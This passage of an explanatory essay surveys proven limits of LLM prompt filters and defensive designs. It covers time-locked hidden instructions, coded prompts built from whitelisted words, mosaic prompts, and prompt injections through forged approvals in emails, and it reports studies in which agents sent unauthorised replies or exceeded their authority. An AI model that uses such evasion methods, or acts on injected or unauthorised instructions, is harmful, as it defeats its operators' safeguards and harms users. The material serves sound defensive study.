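Picking one of the 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word prompts takes log₂(10⁶⁰) ≈ 199 bits, or yes-or-no choices, which is about ten per word. A text in lower-case letters and spaces needs log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits per character. Every possible 41-character text could therefore be assigned its own 20-word prompt, so the permitted words could serve as a code for words not on the list. A shorter whitelist still allows such a code but makes the coded message longer. With two permitted words, the same 41 characters take 195 words.

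Such a code works only if the model can decode it, and any decoding instructions must also pass the whitelist. Most of the 10⁶⁰ prompts are gibberish, but if about 30 words make sense at each position, 30²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ prompts are readable. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 11 trillion years.

People rarely need a code, because common words can describe almost anything, if clumsily. Someone who can't write "burglary" can write about getting into a house while the owners are away. A whitelist therefore restricts vocabulary much more than meaning. To restrict meaning, a filter has to classify prompts by what they mean, and there are proven limits on how well it can do this. The proofs of these limits don't depend on the prompt space being connected.

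### Filters with less time than the model

One of these limits concerns computing time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, if a certain kind of cryptography exists, then for some models no filter much faster than the model can recognise all harmful prompts. They first published the result as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

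The filter in the theorem accepts or rejects each prompt before the model reads it. Its developers can train it by sending prompts to the model and observing the responses, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. It has to accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, such as honest users. These prompts must be varied enough that nobody can easily guess the next one.

The cryptography is a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that anyone can open after a set amount of computation but not much sooner, even with many computers working in parallel. The sender can create the puzzle quickly. The best-known candidate, from 1996, involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but others seem to have to do the squarings one after another.

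The theorem states that for any such source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts with two properties:

- The harmful prompts make this model respond harmfully.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

In the proof, each harmful prompt contains an instruction locked in a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. To a faster program, the puzzle looks like random noise and the whole prompt looks like an innocent one. If a fast filter could distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, it could also be used to distinguish puzzles from noise, which contradicts the assumption that no fast program can do this.

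The prompts in this proof are token sequences, and the argument works with only two tokens. A perfect filter for a finite set of prompts still exists, but in this case it takes about as much time as the model.

The theorem is a worst-case result. Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to look for puzzles, and they don't claim that any deployed model does this. They reply that an outside filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer to a regulator who wants one filter for all models, but an operator can't use it to judge whether a filter is adequate for the model they run.

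The gap in computing time also has to be wide. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the assumption usually protects it only against programs that take at most t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. Suppose t is 10¹², so that a filter 100 times faster than the model takes 10¹⁰ steps. The theorem covers this filter if ε = 0.9, which makes the puzzle secure against programs of up to about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps, but not if ε = 0.5, which lowers the limit to 10⁶. A difference in size alone therefore doesn't determine whether the theorem applies, though Ball and colleagues note that real filters are much smaller than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models like GPT-5.

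An operator can close the gap by giving the filter as much time as the model, for example by running the model on the prompt and judging the response before releasing it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals and at least as many resources as capability. They also prove that a filter on responses can fail even if it has more time than the model. That proof assumes that working out whether a response is harmful takes far more time than the filter has. They acknowledge that filtering responses is easy when the harm is easy to recognise.

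Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, like the wrapper defenses in the trilemma. It assumes that the filter can make only certain kinds of edits, and that some watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a text, survives all of them. Under these assumptions, harmful prompts can also survive the rewriting. The limit on edits plays a similar role to continuity in the trilemma. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that replaces a whole prompt with a fixed safe one, because no watermark survives that replacement, but such a filter still has to detect which prompts to replace.

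Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through and ShieldGemma 79%. They then applied the same filters to the responses of three models that had few safeguards of their own. Depending on the model, the prompt and its response both passed Llama Guard in 20% to 23% of cases, and both passed ShieldGemma in 66% to 71%. Some of the responses that passed may have been harmless.

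Llama Guard therefore stopped more than three quarters of these attacks, a useful reduction but no guarantee. The attacks it missed in this test contained no time-lock puzzles. Results on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defenses, including StruQ, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

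### Deciding what a program will do

Some questions about meaning cannot be answered for every string, however much time the filter has. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules about the string itself, such as a ban on certain words, from semantic rules about its meaning, such as a ban on malware.

To enforce a ban on malware, a filter has to determine what a program does. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

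For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints the word `yes`. Take any program Q that prints nothing, and add an instruction at the end to print `yes`. The extended program prints `yes` exactly if Q finishes, so the checker could also determine whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

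Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A program with finite memory and no further input either finishes or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever, so in principle we can find out which by waiting long enough. Even 1,000 bytes of memory, however, can be in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible states. As with the trilemma, the impossibility result doesn't hold on a finite set, but the exhaustive method is far too slow to use.

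The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects every program it can't prove harmless. Such a filter never accepts a harmful program, but it also rejects some harmless ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much its users need to send code.

Glukhov and colleagues prove another result about filters on responses, for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its response in any way the user describes, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful if the user might know how to decode it. A filter that sees only the response must then either allow all texts or forbid all texts. It cannot allow a text x and forbid a text y, because some code turns y into x, so x might be an encoding of y and must be forbidden too.

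This standard is so strict that even the word `yes` counts as harmful, since it represents a harmful text in some code. A filter that also checks the user's instructions may detect the request for a code, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover such filters.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Even a filter that judges each prompt correctly can fail if the harm comes from a combination of prompts. Suppose a school's writing assistant isn't allowed to write a pupil's essay but may help with outlines and paragraphs. A pupil could request the outline in one conversation and each paragraph in another, then put the essay together. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. A filter that sees one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination, and banning the parts would make the assistant useless.

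Even a system with only two permitted responses can convey one bit per response, so 195 responses could convey the 41-character text from the earlier example. This requires the model to follow unusual instructions reliably and the input filter to let those instructions through.

Mosaic prompts are also limited in practice because the user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. If the parts are single letters, the user must already know the final text and learns nothing from the model. In more realistic cases, the model's contribution varies by task.

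Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring a user's whole history can reveal some combinations, but it doesn't help if the user has several accounts or uses several services.

### The same message in two situations

A filter can also lack the information that determines whether a prompt is harmful. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. It applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which people share it. For an agent, these conditions include what its user has authorised.

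Their theorem compares two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things. In the first, an action is appropriate, such as paying a refund that the department head really did approve. In the second, an attacker has invented the approval. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it observes. Because the observations are identical, p is the same in both situations. The agent makes a mistake in the second situation with probability p and in the first with probability 1 − p, and

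p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 1/2 or more. For example, an agent with p = 0.3 falls for 30% of such attacks and blocks 70% of the corresponding legitimate requests.

The argument doesn't depend on topology, because both situations produce the same prompt, which is a single point in any prompt space. The perfect filter on a finite set of prompts relies on the assumption that the prompt alone determines the harm score f. If f also depends on whether the approval exists, the same prompt can have two scores, and no filter that uses only the prompt can be right in both situations.

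The theorem doesn't imply that the agent is wrong half the time overall. If one of 1,000 identical-looking refund requests is fraudulent, an agent that pays them all makes one mistake, and an agent that rejects them all makes 999. Which policy is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The result also holds only if two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this isn't true of every deployment, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, an agent can check the company's own records for the approval instead of trusting the email. They argue informally that attackers can always invent new claims, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is plausible for an agent with broad powers, but less so for one that performs a few actions with clear conditions.

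To test how current systems handle context, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business emails for an assistant that can send replies. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which in one version suggests that the assistant already has permission to reply and in the other does not. When two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, were given only the email, their AUROC scores for telling the versions apart were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a filter ranks a random email that suggests permission above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

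The assistant also received an instruction from the user. When the user asked for replies, Llama 3.3 70B correctly replied more than 97% of the time. When the user asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54% of the emails with the claim and 50% of those without. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injections, did worse, replying to 88% and 85%.

The false claim made a difference of only three or four percentage points, so most of these mistakes have another cause. The theorem doesn't explain them either, because the user's instruction was in the prompt and the assistant could have used it to tell the two cases apart. But when one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the emails over several rounds to mislead another copy, the second copy sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

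Clearer instructions reduced unauthorised actions. In 100 scenarios, an email thread combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request 65% of the time and GPT-5.4 34%. When the user stated in advance that external emails needed their approval, the rates fell to 12% and 0%. In another test with 300 scenarios, a history of legitimate requests reduced the rate at which agents exceeded their authority, from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents still carried out more than 90% of the permitted requests. But a history that an attacker has influenced can mislead an agent.

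### A list of 20,000 prompts

An operator can avoid judging unfamiliar prompts by accepting only prompts from a fixed list. Suppose a furniture shop's assistant offers 500 templates, such as a question about the delivery time of a product. Each template has one field, which the customer fills in from a menu of 40 values. The number of possible prompts is

500 × 40 = 20,000.

At one second per response, a computer can run all 20,000 prompts in about five and a half hours. If a person spends one minute checking each response, the work takes about 333 hours, or roughly eight working weeks. The perfect filter for this prompt space is then a table with one row for each prompt.

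Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar design, in which the designer approves every template in advance. They suggest finding templates by grouping requests that users sent to earlier systems. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, each prompt has a single response, so the operator can store the responses and no longer needs to run the model. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, an attacker then can't exploit the model's weaknesses, but a lookup table is far less useful than a language model.

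Most services choose tokens partly at random, so one harmless response doesn't prove that the next will be harmless. If 300 independent runs of a prompt all produce harmless responses, the operator can be 95% confident that the probability of a harmful response is less than about 1%. To have the same confidence for all 20,000 prompts at once, the operator needs 1,284 harmless runs of each, or about 26 million in total. Even then, a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 10,000 harmful responses in a million uses. Storing approved responses avoids this problem, but it doesn't work for responses that have to include current information.

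The tests also cover only prompts that start a new conversation. If customers can send two prompts in a row, there are 400 million sequences to check, and with five there are 3.2 × 10²¹. The operator has to repeat the tests after every change to the model.

Even a complete set of tests can't show that a command is always harmless, because that can depend on context. A command to cancel an order is harmful if it comes from someone other than the customer who placed it, though harmless otherwise. The list can guarantee which command the system receives, but the system still needs a password or some other check to verify the sender.

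The main drawback of a closed list is that the assistant can no longer respond to unexpected requests. For example, a customer whose sofa arrived with only three legs the day before moving house may find no template that fits. The list rejects many more safe prompts than even a strict character whitelist, because it specifies the whole prompt and not only its characters.

### One free-text field

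Now suppose the shop replaces one of the menus with a text box for up to 100 lower-case letters and spaces. The number of texts that fill the box is

27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴³.

The tests of the other 499 templates remain valid, but an attacker will use the text box. The operator again has to judge prompts that nobody has tested, so a single free-text field removes the guarantee for the whole system.

Free text can also enter the model without a text box. One template that Glukhov and colleagues give for an email assistant asks for a summary of an email from a particular sender. The user's prompt comes from the list, but the model also reads the email, which an outsider wrote. The system would be testable only if the list covered everything the model reads, including documents, web pages and tool results.

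A field is safer if an exact rule limits it to a small set of values, such as the roughly 3,650 dates in the next ten years. Another option is to keep the field's content away from the model. In the design by Glukhov and colleagues, a template can contain a variable whose content the software stores separately. The model reads only the variable's name, so tests of the model remain valid whatever the content is. This protection ends if a later component passes the content to a language model.

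### A model that chooses from a list

A system can also let users write freely while keeping the list of actions closed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. A language model reads the user's request and chooses one of several predefined actions. Ordinary software then carries out the action, and the model never sees the result.

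In one of their examples, a customer service assistant can do three things:

- give the customer a link to their last order
- direct them to the page for changing their password
- direct them to the page for changing their payment details

If the software rejects any output that is not on this list, an adversarial prompt can at worst make the model choose the wrong action. For example, the customer might receive a link to the password page instead of one to their order. We can establish this limit from the list alone, without knowing how the model works or which prompts it will receive.

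The guarantee depends on which actions are on the list. If one of them deletes the customer's account, a wrong choice can do serious damage. Any fields the model fills in also need strict limits, since a command to send an email with any text to any address would allow almost as much as having no list.

Actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination, as with mosaic prompts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this can happen with an assistant that works with files. They also consider general input and output filters insufficient, because these make attacks harder but can't rule them out.

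In one version, described for a furniture shop, the operator writes a list of acceptable requests. The software compares an embedding of the customer's message with embeddings of the listed requests. If one is similar enough, the software carries out that listed request. Attackers can manipulate the comparison, but the result should still be a request that the operator considers safe. The drawback is that the software blocks legitimate requests that the operator didn't foresee.

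In this design, the embeddings lie in a connected vector space and the listed requests form a discrete set. A continuous function from a connected space to a discrete set is constant, so a continuous selector would choose the same request for every message. A useful selector therefore has to jump from one request to another somewhere in the vector space, and the theorem about continuous defenses doesn't apply to it. Messages near a jump may lead to the wrong request, but that request is still on the list.

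If an assistant also needs to present the result in natural language, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the customer's original message before a model writes the answer, so that the message can't influence the wording. The model then sees only the selected request and the result. Any text from outsiders in the result, such as product reviews, can still influence the answer.

The pattern is less suitable for tasks that depend on the content of documents. In another case study, an assistant sorts and renames files on a user's computer. With predefined commands, it is immune to instructions hidden in the files because the model never reads the files, but it loses most of its ability to search by meaning. As a compromise, separate copies of the model can each read one file and answer only yes or no, for example on whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file then can't affect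 the other files, but it can still cause a wrong answer about itself, which may lead the software to move or copy a file it should have left alone.

### Reducing the dimension of the interface

Bhatt and colleagues similarly respond to their own theorem by recommending reducing the effective dimension of the prompt interface through standard formats, restricted parameters and limits on prompt length. Their reason is that the cost of defense grows as Nᵈ, where N is the number of divisions per dimension and d is the number of dimensions. *The Engineering Prescription*, on the companion website, describes reducing the dimension as the only one of their four recommendations that directly reduces the attacker's cost advantage.

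In a form with menus, the formula has a simple meaning: d is the number of fields and N is the number of values per field. With 40 values per field, each of the 500 templates allows the following numbers of prompts:

| Fields per template | Prompts per template | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 32 million |
| 5 | 102.4 million | 51.2 billion |

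Removing a field therefore reduces the number of prompts to test by a factor of 40. Halving the number of values in each of five menus reduces it by a factor of only 32.

Limiting the length of free text is much less effective. For the largest K2-Horizon model, lowering the limit from 100 tokens to 10 still leaves about 10⁵⁴ possible prompts. To make exhaustive testing practical, an operator has to restrict what users can write as well as how much.

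The action-selector pattern applies the same advice to the model's output. Users can still write anything, but there are few enough possible actions for the operator to examine each one.

*The Engineering Prescription* warns that none of its recommendations makes a defense complete, because some boundary prompts always remain. This is true as long as the prompt space is connected. If the operator limits the interface to a finite list of prompts that is short enough to test in full, tests every prompt and stores the approved responses, the defense can be complete for that list without contradicting the theorem.
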